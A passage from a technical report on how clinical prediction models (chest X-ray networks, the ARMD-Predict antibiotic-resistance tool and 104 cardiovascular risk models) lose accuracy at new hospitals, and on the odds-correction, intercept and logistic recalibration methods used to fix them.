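Rafferty and Rajan found far larger losses with seven types of network. Their DenseNet-161 had an AUC of 0.921 at NIH and 0.516 at Stanford, which is hardly better than guessing. But Bouaziz and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 when they trained networks at one of these hospitals and tested them at the other, close to Chapagai and colleagues' result. Rafferty and Rajan's figures also vary widely between similar networks. When trained in Boston and tested in Spain, ResNet101 had an AUC of 0.860 and ResNeXt101 had an AUC of 0.485. Rafferty and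 Rajan trained each network only once, and something in their training or image preparation probably contributed to the near-random results. A moderate drop in AUC, as in the pneumonia study, is more plausible than a drop to near 0.5.

Large pretrained networks may do better. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) reports that CheXFound, a network pretrained on a large and varied set of X-rays, outperformed other pretrained networks on three collections from outside its training data. It could still be less accurate on those collections than on X-rays from its training sources, and its predictions could still depend on where an image came from.

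Thresholds chosen at one hospital worked poorly at others, even where the model still ranked patients well. With thresholds chosen at NIH, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema there was 0.83. The share of enlarged hearts it detected fell from 41% to 14%. Fixed thresholds mostly had the opposite effect in Rafferty and Rajan's tests, where many networks flagged almost every patient at the new hospital. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a threshold chosen elsewhere will cause false alarms rather than missed cases.

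Heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction do not solve this problem. DeGrave and colleagues used them to discover that their networks relied on markers and image edges, and argued that hospitals should require such explanations before using a network. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap could reveal that an individual prediction was wrong. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector that already used the network's confidence. The detector's AUC rose by at most 0.011. The heatmap usually looked as plausible when the network wrongly reported a disease as when it was right. Confidence was a better but still modest guide. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive findings lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points.

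Recalibrating a network on one hospital's patients can make its confidence misleading at another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one constant and so changes the spread of the predictions without changing the intercept. A constant derived from Stanford patients did not consistently improve calibration on X-rays from Boston. The constant was below 1, so it pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the network more confident in its wrong predictions.

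## Antibiotic-resistance predictions shifted to each hospital's own rate

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind a newer tool for choosing antibiotics. The models estimate whether a given antibiotic will work against the bacteria in a patient's sample. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the tool's built-in odds correction shifts the estimates to that rate.

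Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic 24 to 72 hours before the laboratory reports which drugs the bacteria resist. An ineffective drug leaves the infection untreated, while an unnecessarily broad one encourages resistance. A model can use the patient's history to predict resistance, whereas the hospital's antibiogram, a table of how often each drug works against each organism, is the same for every patient.

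### Data, ranking and calibration

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues collected 7.5 million laboratory results from about 240,000 patients at Stanford, East Carolina University Health, UT Southwestern in Dallas and Mass General Brigham in Boston. Each result shows whether one organism from one culture was susceptible to one antibiotic. They counted intermediate results as resistant, because an intermediate result does not justify using the drug at its standard dose.

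Each combination of antibiotic, sample type and care setting has its own model, fitted with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs include earlier resistant cultures, recent antibiotics, invasive procedures, other illnesses, blood tests and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The web tool offers 23 models trained on data from all four hospitals.

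The median AUC was 0.77 for inpatient urine cultures and 0.70 for inpatient blood cultures. Ampicillin resistance was among the hardest to predict, with an AUC of 0.63 in inpatient urine cultures. It depends largely on the organism, since *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is almost always resistant and *Enterococcus faecalis* almost never is, but doctors prescribe before the organism has been identified.

The models ranked patients about equally well at all four hospitals, with median AUCs between 0.69 and 0.72. But every hospital had supplied training data, so these figures do not measure how well the models would work at a new hospital. Models trained only at Stanford performed unevenly elsewhere. In the worst case among the inpatient urine models, the AUC for vancomycin fell from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina. The AUC was also about 0.04 lower when the researchers trained on earlier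 patients and tested on later ones than when they split patients randomly.

They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bands and averages the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each band. The median error of the 23 models was only 0.6 percentage points. This figure is optimistic because they used the same test patients to choose between each model's original and recalibrated predictions and to calculate the reported error. They also fitted one recalibration curve for all four hospitals together, so predictions could be too high at one hospital and too low at another without affecting the overall error much.

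### Deriving the correction from Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a patient's findings are among diseased people as among healthy ones. It was 2.72 for a marker value of 1.5 in the earlier example. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated model gives these odds at the hospitals that trained it:

model odds = likelihood ratio × training-rate odds

In a prevalence shift, findings are distributed the same way within each group at both hospitals, so the likelihood ratio carries over. Dividing the model odds by the training-rate odds recovers it, and multiplying by the local odds gives the right answer for the new hospital:

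local odds = model odds × (local-rate odds / training-rate odds)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so on the log-odds scale the multiplication becomes an addition. This is the formula in the ARMD-Predict tool:

logit(local) = logit(model) − logit(training rate) + logit(local rate)

In the marker example, the disease rate rises from 20% to 50%. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 4, which is the same as adding 1.39 to every linear predictor. For a patient with a marker value of 1.5, the predicted risk rises from 40% at the first hospital to 73% at the second. The same correction raises a prediction of 5% to 17% and one of 80% to 94%, so the change in percentage points is largest in the middle of the scale.

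### The same ranking with different alarms

Multiplying every patient's odds by 4 leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold flags more patients. An alarm set at a predicted risk of 30% goes off at marker values above 1.04 with the uncorrected model and above −0.35 with the corrected one. Among 1,000 patients at the second hospital, 500 of them diseased, the uncorrected alarm flags 242 diseased patients and 75 healthy ones, while the corrected alarm flags about 455 diseased patients and 318 healthy ones. The extra alarms are appropriate if the hospital chose 30% by weighing the harms of treating and not treating. If it chose 30% to keep the number of alarms within what its staff could handle, it has to raise the threshold to 63%, which flags the same patients as before.

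A cutoff chosen to make a certain share of decisions correct may not achieve that share at another hospital. For ceftriaxone in inpatient urine, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues looked for a cutoff above which at least 95% of samples were susceptible, so that doctors could safely choose a narrower drug. The cutoff identified 55% of the susceptible samples in a group where 13.5% of samples were resistant. At a hospital with twice the odds of resistance, a rate of 24%, only about 90% of samples above the same cutoff would be susceptible if the predictions were left uncorrected. Correcting the predictions does not by itself restore the 95%, because that figure is an average over all samples above the cutoff, so the hospital would have to choose the cutoff again.

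### How the correction did at hospitals left out of training

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the correction. They trained models on data from three hospitals, recalibrated them on further patients from those three, and applied them to a fourth. They then shifted the predictions to match the fourth hospital's resistance rate. They repeated this process so that each of the four hospitals was left out of training once.

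| Combinations of hospital and model | Number | Improved | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance rate differed by 3 points or more | 5 | 4 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Smaller difference | 15 | 11 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| All | 20 | 15 | 0.044 | 0.033 |

The middle row follows from the other two. As expected, the correction helped most where the rates differed most, but this is based on only five combinations. The hospitals are also unusually similar for a test of this kind, with between 18% and 23% of all results at each showing resistance.

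To study a larger gap, the researchers resampled the test patients until 40% of the results were resistant. The correction reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. Resampling by outcome changes only the resistance rate, so the correction's assumption was bound to hold. A real hospital with 40% resistance would probably differ in other ways too.

The comparison between hospitals also used the resistance rate of the patients in the test, a rate no hospital knows in advance. In practice, a hospital would use a rate from a past antibiogram. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues recommend fixing that rate before a prospective test begins, but nobody has run such a test yet.

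### Counting high-risk patients twice

The correction makes predictions too high when the model's predictors already explain the hospital's higher rate. Suppose patients with a previous resistant culture have a 50% risk of resistance and all others have a 10% risk. At the training hospitals, half the patients have had a resistant culture, so the overall rate is 30%. At a new hospital, three quarters have had one, so the rate is 40%, but the risk within each group is the same.

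This is a covariate shift, and the model needs no correction. It predicts 50% for more of the patients, so its average prediction already rises to 40%. If the hospital still enters its rate of 40%, the tool multiplies all the odds by 1.56. Predictions of 10% become 15%, predictions of 50% become 61%, and the average becomes 49%. This counts the high-risk patients twice, through their histories and through the hospital's rate.

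This error could affect ARMD-Predict. A measure of earlier resistance was the most important input in 13 of its 23 models, and recent antibiotic use was among the top ten in 19. If a hospital has more resistance because its patients have taken more antibiotics, the models would already account for that. The improvement in four of the five combinations with a larger gap suggests the inputs explained only part of the difference between these hospitals.

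A hospital can avoid double counting by comparing its observed rate with the model's average prediction for its own patients, instead of with the training rate. Janssen and colleagues proposed this in 2009 for a model of severe pain after surgery. Their correction factor is the odds of the observed rate divided by the odds of the average prediction. In the example with previous cultures, the observed rate and the average prediction are both 40%, so the factor is 1 and the predictions do not change.

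Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021) re-examined the pain data in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*. Severe pain occurred in 62.0% of the original patients and 36.1% of the new ones. The model's average prediction for the new patients was 57.7%, so their characteristics explained only a little of the fall. Janssen's factor, which compares the odds at the new patients' observed rate with the odds at their average prediction, is 0.414. A correction based only on the two observed rates would multiply the odds by 0.346, which counts the effect of patient characteristics twice because the model's predictions already include it.

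### Re-estimating the intercept

Janssen's factor itself always corrects too little. It is the odds ratio that would correct a patient whose risk equalled the average, but applying one odds ratio to many different risks does not change their average by the same ratio. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give an example with two equally sized groups whose true risks are 10% and 50%, for which a model predicts 14.3% and 60%. Multiplying the odds by 2/3 would correct both groups exactly. But the average prediction is 37.1% and the observed rate is 30%, which gives a factor of 0.725. The corrected predictions are then 10.8% and 52.1%, still too high. The error grows with the spread of the predictions, so it is largest for models that separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

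Intercept recalibration avoids both double counting and this shortfall. It fits a logistic regression to local patients, with the model's linear predictor as an offset (a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1). The regression estimates only a constant, called the calibration intercept, and the hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the exponential of this constant. A hospital can get the same result by applying Janssen's factor, recalculating it from the corrected predictions, and repeating until the average prediction matches the observed rate.

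This method requires a prediction and an outcome for each patient. A hospital with only summary data can use an approximation by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, which needs the observed rate and the mean and variance of the predictions. They tested it on ACCEPT, a model for flare-ups of chronic lung disease, in 571 patients who had not had a flare-up before. Intercept recalibration gave a ratio of 0.358, the approximation gave 0.362, and the simple factor was 0.403. For the pain model, they read the variance off a published graph and obtained 0.375, which is between the odds correction's 0.346 and Janssen's 0.414.

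Intercept recalibration is the simplest update that uses local outcomes, and researchers have measured its effect on 104 cardiovascular models. An odds correction needs only the outcome rate, not individual outcomes, so a related adjustment can fit heart-risk scores to national disease rates.

### Estimating the rate without diagnoses

Some hospitals do not even know their rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the predictions alone. ARMD-Predict's correction formula comes from the same paper. Their procedure starts with the training rate and repeats two steps:

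1. Correct every patient's probability using the current estimate of the rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

In the marker example, the estimate starts at 20%. Predictions at the second hospital average 25%, which becomes the next estimate. Correcting the predictions for a 25% rate raises their average to 29%. With enough patients, further rounds bring the estimate to 50%, where it stops changing. This is an example of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some data is missing, in this case the diagnoses.

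An older method estimates the new hospital's disease rate using the model's sensitivity and specificity from the training data. With the uncorrected 30% threshold, the model flags 48.4% of diseased patients and 14.9% of healthy ones. If it flags 31.7% of patients at the new hospital, the only disease rate consistent with all three figures is 50%.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on public data about diabetes, breast tumours and liver disorders. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of patients from two classes, then applied them to groups in which only 20% of patients belonged to one class.

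| Data | EM estimate of the 20% rate | Correct before adjustment | Correct after EM adjustment | Correct using the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast tumours | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The adjustment recovered most of the available gain for diabetes and liver disorders. But Saerens and colleagues had created the difference in rates by leaving out patients from one class, so again only the rate had changed. They also provide a statistical test for a change in rate, because in simulations an unnecessary adjustment made the classifications very slightly worse.

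Godau and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, extended this work to 30 medical image classification tasks. They found that ignoring a change in prevalence can seriously harm calibration, the choice of decision threshold and the assessment of performance. Some measures of performance depend on prevalence. If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, nine in ten positive results are right when half the patients are ill, but only about one in three when 5% are. Godau and colleagues also report that the new prevalence can be estimated accurately from the data, and they propose a workflow that adjusts a classifier to it without any new labelled images. Such adjustments are not yet routine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding early cancer in the oesophagus,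 states that the usual way of developing models does not sufficiently address prevalence shift.

Label-free estimates are risky because they are calculated as if every change in the predictions came from a change in the disease rate. In the example with previous resistant cultures, the share of patients with such a culture rises from a half to three quarters. If only the resistance rate had changed, it would have to be 82.5% to explain this rise, so the procedure estimates 82.5% when the true rate is 40%. The corrected predictions don't reveal the mistake, because they also average 82.5%. A different X-ray scanner could cause the same kind of error by shifting a network's scores.

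The following table gives the ratio by which each method would multiply the odds in the two invented examples and in the pain data.

| Method | Local information needed | Marker, rate 20% to 50% | More previous resistant cultures, rate 30% to 40% | Pain after surgery, rate 62% to 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds correction | Disease rate | 4 | 1.56 | 0.346 |
| Janssen's factor | Disease rate and average prediction | 3.1 | 1 | 0.414 |
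| Intercept recalibration | Predictions and outcomes | 4 | 1 | about 0.375 |
| Label-free estimate | Predictions | 4 | 11 | not calculated |
| Correct ratio | | 4 | 1 | unknown |

### When one ratio is enough

A correction can match the local rate and still be wrong. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025), a paper on credit risk, points out that more than one transformation can reach the same target. For example, a model might predict resistance rates of 10% and 50% for two equal-sized groups of patients at a hospital where the true overall rate is 40%. Multiplying the odds by 1.75 gives 16% and 64%. Multiplying the probabilities by 4/3 gives 13% and 67%, and raising only the second group gives 10% and 70%. All three corrections average 40%, so choosing between them requires data on each group or an assumption about what changed.

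An odds correction based on two rates assumes a prevalence shift. This assumption is most plausible for diagnostic models, but it fails even there if the diseased patients differ from those in the training data. For example, "resistant to ampicillin" covers several organisms, so a hospital with more resistance because it sees more *Klebsiella* may have resistant patients with different histories from those in the training data.

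Intercept recalibration requires only that the model's log-odds be off by the same amount for every patient, whatever the reason. If an assay reads 0.5 too high and the disease rate is unchanged, an odds correction does nothing, while intercept recalibration subtracts the 0.5. When the error differs between patients, as with the imprecise assay that halved the marker's correct coefficient, a new intercept corrects only the average. Neither method can repair a model that was miscalibrated in this way at the original hospitals, so Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues recalibrated their models before shifting them.

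The local rate also has to be accurate. If 20 of 100 local cultures are resistant, the odds are 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.41, so the correction could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. The rate must count intermediate results as resistant, as the model does, and describe the patients who will receive predictions. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples susceptible to ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. A single hospital-wide rate would suit few of those units. Entering a separate rate for each unit could again count some differences between patients twice, because the models already take into account whether a culture came from intensive care, an emergency department or an ordinary ward.

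## 104 cardiovascular models tested in clinical-trial patients

Adding a constant to every patient's log-odds corrects a model only if its error is the same for every patient. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how often this correction is enough. They tested 104 published models on patients from 17 clinical trials, using 158 model-trial pairs. They updated the models in three ways and measured what each update corrected.

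### Matching models to trials

The models came from a Tufts Medical Center registry of cardiovascular models published from 1990 to 2015. Gulati and colleagues considered 674 of them, for three groups: healthy people at risk of cardiovascular disease, patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), and patients with heart failure.

Research staff looked for trials with a population and outcome similar to each model's, and clinicians reviewed the candidates. The team matched a model to a trial only if the trial data were complete enough to calculate the model's prediction for each patient. Just 15% of the models passed, ranging from 6% for acute coronary syndrome to 32% for prevention. The others usually failed because the trials had not recorded one of the predictors or had defined it differently. The 104 models are therefore a convenience sample that favours those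 with commonly recorded predictors. A hospital that wants to use a published model can also find that its own records define a predictor differently or lack it.

Clinicians who didn't know the model's original AUC or the outcome rates then graded how closely each trial's patients resembled the model's original ones. They called a model and trial "related" if they found no clinically relevant difference in eligibility, place of recruitment or patient characteristics, and "distantly related" if they found any. There were 57 related and 101 distantly related pairs.

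The grading required specialist knowledge. In *Performance of Heart Failure Clinical Prediction Models*, Upshaw, Nelson and colleagues compared the type of heart failure, how strongly the heart pumped, and the continent and years of enrolment. They matched 14 models for acute heart failure to a trial called EVEREST and graded 13 of the pairs as distantly related, in most cases because EVEREST enrolled only patients whose hearts pumped weakly, while the models' developers had included patients regardless of pumping strength.

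### How much of the loss came from the patients

The median AUC was 0.76 in the original patients and 0.64 in the trials. The median loss was 49% when counting only the part of the AUC above 0.5, as van Amsterdam did. It was 30% for related pairs and 55% for distantly related pairs.

Trials select patients by strict criteria, so their participants are more alike than ordinary patients and harder to rank. To separate this effect from faults in the models, Gulati and colleagues used the model-based C-statistic, which is the AUC a model would have in the new patients if all its predictions were correct. If two patients have predicted risks p and q, the chance that the first has the outcome and the second does not is p × (1 − q). The statistic adds up these chances over all pairs of patients:

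model-based C = (sum of p × (1 − q) over pairs with p above q) / (sum of p × (1 − q) over all pairs)

Pairs with equal predictions count half in the numerator. The AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62 in the earlier example with two risk groups come from this calculation. The calculation uses the predictions but not the outcomes, so a weaker link between predictors and outcome at the new site cannot lower the result. If the model's actual AUC at the second hospital were 0.58, the fall from 0.74 to 0.62 would be due to the patients there being more alike, and the further fall to 0.58 would be due to faults in the model.

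In the trials, the median model-based C-statistic was 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the lost discrimination to more uniform patients and half to the models. Based on the three medians (0.76, 0.68 and 0.64), the patients' share would be closer to two thirds, but the medians do not cover the same model-trial pairs because 28 of the models had no published original AUC.

The overall figure also combines conditions with very different results. Upshaw and colleagues report separate results for acute and chronic heart failure, and *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Gulati, Brazil and colleagues, 2021) gives those for prevention. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the team's full report to its funder, covers all the conditions and gives the total as 108 models instead of 104.

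| Condition | Pairs | Original AUC | Model-based C | AUC in the trials | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 28 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Prevention | 88 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All | 158 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Models for acute coronary syndrome and acute heart failure ranked the trial patients almost as well as correct models would have, so the fall in the acute heart failure models' AUC from 0.76 to 0.67 does not mean that they had failed. The chronic heart failure models did have a serious fault, since their AUC was 0.07 below what their own predictions implied.

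A gap of this kind can have several causes. The developers may have fitted the model to chance patterns in too few patients (overfitting), the predictors may be more weakly linked to the outcome in the new patients, or the trial may have measured them differently. Among the acute heart failure models, those developed on small groups of patients tended to fall furthest below the model-based figure, which points to overfitting. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a further benchmark, the AUC after refitting the same predictors on the new patients. A considerable rise in AUC after refitting means the old coefficients were wrong for these patients, while little or no rise means the predictors predict the outcome less well in them.

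### Predictions that were too extreme

Gulati and colleagues could assess calibration in 132 of the 158 pairs. The median calibration slope was 0.77 for related pairs and 0.59 for distantly related ones, so predictions were typically too extreme in both groups.

They also measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk and divided it by the outcome rate. The median was 0.53, so in a trial where 10% of patients had the outcome, a typical model's predictions were off by about 5 percentage points. The median was nearly the same for related pairs (0.53) and distantly related ones (0.52). A specialist's judgement that two groups of patients were alike therefore helped predict the slope, but not the size of the error in predicted risk.

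Upshaw and colleagues found the largest errors in four models of in-hospital death, which they tested in the EVEREST trial. The models' average errors were 1.4 to 7.1 times the outcome rate. A prediction can be too low by at most the observed risk, so errors this large mean the models predicted far too many deaths. In the same trial, models of death over 3 to 18 months had much smaller average errors, 0.06 to 0.6 times the outcome rate.

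### Logistic recalibration and local refitting

The updates differ in how many numbers they estimate from local patients' data. LP is the original model's linear predictor, and x₁ to xₖ are its k predictors.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept recalibration | a + LP | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration | a + b × LP | 2 |
| Local refitting | a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ | k + 1 |

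In logistic recalibration, a hospital fits a logistic regression to its own patients' data, using the original model's linear predictor as the only variable. The fitted coefficient of the linear predictor, b, is the calibration slope. If b is below 1, the update makes the predictions less extreme.

In the earlier marker example, the original linear predictor is the marker value minus 1.89. At a hospital with the same 20% disease rate but a noisier assay, the correct predictor is half the marker value minus 1.64. Logistic recalibration with b = 0.5 and a = −0.69 produces exactly this predictor. The predicted risk for a marker value of 3 falls from 75% to 47%, and for a value of −1 it rises from 5% to 11%. The order of the patients does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.69.

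Local refitting keeps the same predictors but estimates each coefficient again, so it can change how patients rank by risk. In the thrombosis model, distended veins add 0.53 and cancer adds 0.50, so a patient with only distended veins ranks just above one with only cancer. If cancer should add 1.0 at a new clinic and the other coefficients are right, the patient with only cancer should rank higher. Refitting can make that change, whereas multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number keeps the original order.

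Gulati and colleagues' intercept update may not have been strict intercept recalibration. Upshaw and colleagues write that they used the difference in outcome rates between the original and trial patients. This odds correction can count differences between patients twice. Gulati and colleagues left out the 26 pairs for which they could not compare the two rates, which suggests that they used the same method. If so, their results may understate how much fitting a new intercept to individual outcomes can help.

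### What each update repaired

Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful at a decision threshold if its net benefit was lower than that of the better of two defaults, treating everyone or treating no one. They checked thresholds of half the outcome rate, the outcome rate and twice the outcome rate, and then the whole range from half to twice.

| | Original model | New intercept | Logistic recalibration | Local refitting |
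|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reduction in calibration error | | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Harmful at half the outcome rate | 55% | 49% | 19% | 17% |
| Harmful at the outcome rate | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful at twice the outcome rate | 44% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Harmful anywhere in the range | 91% | 73% | 53% | 48% |

Replacing the intercept removed more than half of the typical model's calibration error but prevented little of the harm at the outer thresholds. Logistic recalibration, which estimates one more number, prevented much more of that harm. Refitting every coefficient prevented little additional harm.

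A new intercept helped more when the slope was closer to 1. It removed 81% of the median error for acute heart failure models, whose median slope was 0.87, but only 23% for chronic heart failure models, whose median slope was 0.46. For the chronic models, logistic recalibration then removed 94% of the remaining error. A hospital can therefore estimate the slope first and change only the intercept if the slope is close to 1.

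### Why harm depends on the threshold

A model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone only if the patients it leaves untreated have an observed risk below the threshold, and a higher net benefit than treating no one only if the patients it flags have an observed risk above it. Both conditions follow from how net benefit weights false positives.

When the threshold equals the average risk, these are easy conditions to meet. Any model that ranks patients better than chance should flag a group with above-average risk and leave a group with below-average risk. Treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero at this threshold, and the model's net benefit simplifies to:

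net benefit = outcome rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the threshold equals the average risk, a model's net benefit is negative only if the patients it flags have the outcome less often than the patients it doesn't flag. The new intercept put some predictions above the average risk and some below it, and all 132 updated models then had a positive net benefit at this threshold. This result was almost mathematically guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the models were good. The benefit may also be small. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in patients with and without the outcome, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.64 achieves about a fifth of a perfect model's net benefit at this threshold.

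When doctors treat patients above half the average risk, the model must identify patients whose risk really is below that threshold. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients will have the outcome, and doctors treat at a risk of 5% or more. The model predicts a 3% risk for 300 patients, so they go untreated, but 6% of them have the outcome. This misses 18 patients who needed treatment and spares 282 who did not. At a 5% threshold, each unneeded treatment counts one nineteenth as much as a missed case, so sparing the 282 offsets only 14.8 of the 18 missed cases, and the model does slightly more harm than treating everyone. At a 10% threshold, each unneeded treatment counts one ninth as much, so sparing the 282 would offset 31.3 missed cases, and leaving the same 300 patients untreated is clearly right.

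A slope below 1 means that predicted risks are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. For example, if the slope is 0.64, the median, and a new intercept makes a prediction of 10% correct, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 6.4%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 15.7%. The error is zero near the average risk and grows with distance from it, so a new intercept does little to correct predictions at thresholds far from the average.

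Such an error can affect treatment. For example, US guidelines in 2013 recommended statins for people without diabetes whose ten-year cardiovascular risk was at least 7.5% according to the Pooled Cohort Equations. Gulati, Brazil and colleagues cite evidence that these equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in more recent groups of patients. A person at the threshold would then have had a true risk of 3.0% to 4.3%.

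Gulati and colleagues advise using a typical model only for decisions whose risk threshold is near the average risk, particularly where nobody can update the model. This rules out some of the uses doctors most want a model for, such as finding the few patients who can safely go without a treatment that helps most people.

### Updates scored on the patients used to fit them

Gulati and colleagues fitted every update to the trial's own patients. Their article mentions no held-out patients, bootstrap or other way of correcting the updated models' results, and Upshaw and colleagues say only that they repeated all the performance measures on the updated models. The comparison therefore favored the updated models. A logistic recalibration always has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 in the patients used to fit it, so a very large fall in calibration error was almost guaranteed.

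This advantage grows with the number of estimates. A new intercept requires one estimate and logistic recalibration requires two, while refitting the heart failure models required between 4 and 14. EVEREST had 4,133 patients and 1,080 deaths, and in a trial that large, 14 estimates would cause little overfitting in models that predict death over a year or more. Overfitting is more likely for rarer outcomes, such as death in hospital.

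The comparison between refitting and logistic recalibration is still informative because the bias favours refitting. Even with this advantage, refitting reduced the number of harmful models only from 70 to 63 out of 132, and in new patients the difference could disappear or reverse. Refitting increased the share of models with a positive net benefit at a threshold of twice the outcome rate from 56% to 76%, but the same bias affects this figure. Simulations and data on Swedish heart patients give a fairer comparison at different local sample sizes.

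*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a study of high blood pressure in Norway, supports the case for simple updates. The existing Framingham model overestimated risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher predicted risks. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit on a test set was close to that of the best new models. In the full group of 17,852 people, the original Framingham model and its refitted versions had almost identical AUCs, between 0.787 and 0.789.

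The definition of harm biases the results in the opposite direction, making the models look worse. Gulati and colleagues counted a model as harmful if its net benefit fell even slightly below the default anywhere between half and twice the outcome rate, which can happen by chance. If a model leaves 20 patients untreated at a 5% threshold and their true risk is 4%, two or more of them will still have the outcome about one time in five, and the model will seem harmful. The full report to the funder used a less strict test that counted only the three separate thresholds. By that measure, 83% of the original models were harmful. The share fell to 60% after a new intercept and 34% after logistic recalibration, and refitting did not improve it further.

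Testing on trial patients probably exaggerates the harm too. When patients are alike, few have a true risk below half or above twice the average, so a model can add little benefit at those thresholds. The same model could be useful at those thresholds in an ordinary hospital, where patients vary more. Gulati and colleagues also based the thresholds on the outcome rates, not on the harms and benefits of particular treatments. The 91% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many models would harm patients in practice. The comparison between updates is more reliable, because all the updates were tested on the same patients with the same definition of harm.

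### What 2,030 published validations add

Models lost much more discrimination in the trials than in published studies. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for all published tests of the 1,382 models in the Tufts registry and found 2,030 tests. The median AUC was 0.77 in the original patients and 0.73 in the new ones. The median loss was 11% of the AUC above 0.5, compared with 49% in the trials.

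Wessler and colleagues write that 81% of the validations had an AUC below the original. That figure seems to include validations of models with no published original AUC. They counted 795 validations with a lower AUC and 352 with the same or a higher one, so 69% had a lower AUC.

The trial patients were more uniform, which explains part of the difference between the two studies. According to the report to the funder, the AUC in the trials was a median 11% below the model-based AUC, which accounts for this uniformity, for related pairs and 33% below it for distantly related pairs. The losses in the published validations, unadjusted for case mix, were 9% and 17%. After the adjustment for uniform patients, the losses for related pairs were similar in the two studies, but distantly related pairs still did worse in the trials.

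Published results may also be too favourable. Validations published in the same article as the original model showed losses 9.8 percentage points smaller than validations by unconnected teams. After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, the difference was 5.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Gulati and colleagues tested every model themselves, so their results did not depend on which validations researchers chose to publish.

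Models developed with weaker methods also tended to lose more discrimination. The team checked 556 models for weaknesses such as too few patients with the outcome, poor handling of missing data and no correction for overfitting, and rated 95% of them as having a high risk of bias. The median loss of discrimination was 12% for these models and 0.9% for those with a low risk of bias, although only 20 models were in the low-risk group.

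Even a model that has been validated many times can perform unpredictably at the next hospital. In 94 tests of one version of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model whose predictions drifted too high in Great Britain and Ireland, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Of the 1,382 models, 807 (58%) had no published external validation.

Published studies rarely report the calibration data a hospital needs to choose how to update a model. Wessler and colleagues found no information on calibration in new patients for 86% of the models. When researchers did report calibration, they most often used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives only a P value. That value tends to shrink as studies get larger, so it doesn't show how far off the predictions are. It also doesn't show whether the intercept or the slope is wrong.

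## Heart-risk scores recalibrated for other countries

Gulati and colleagues needed each patient's outcome to update their 104 models. Few countries have followed a representative group of healthy adults for ten years, but most publish death rates. Developers of heart-risk scores have therefore found ways to recalibrate them using only national statistics.

Doctors use heart-risk scores to decide which people without cardiovascular disease should take statins or blood pressure drugs. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores that guidelines recommend. Much of the research on recalibration concerns five of these scores.

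| Score | Data used to develop it | Outcome predicted over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham, 1998 and 2002 versions | US cohorts | Coronary heart disease |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, 2013 | 24,626 people in US cohorts | Heart attack, stroke or coronary death |
| QRISK3, 2017 | 7.9 million UK general practice patients | Coronary disease, stroke or mini-stroke |
| SCORE2, 2021 | 677,684 people in 45 cohorts | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death |
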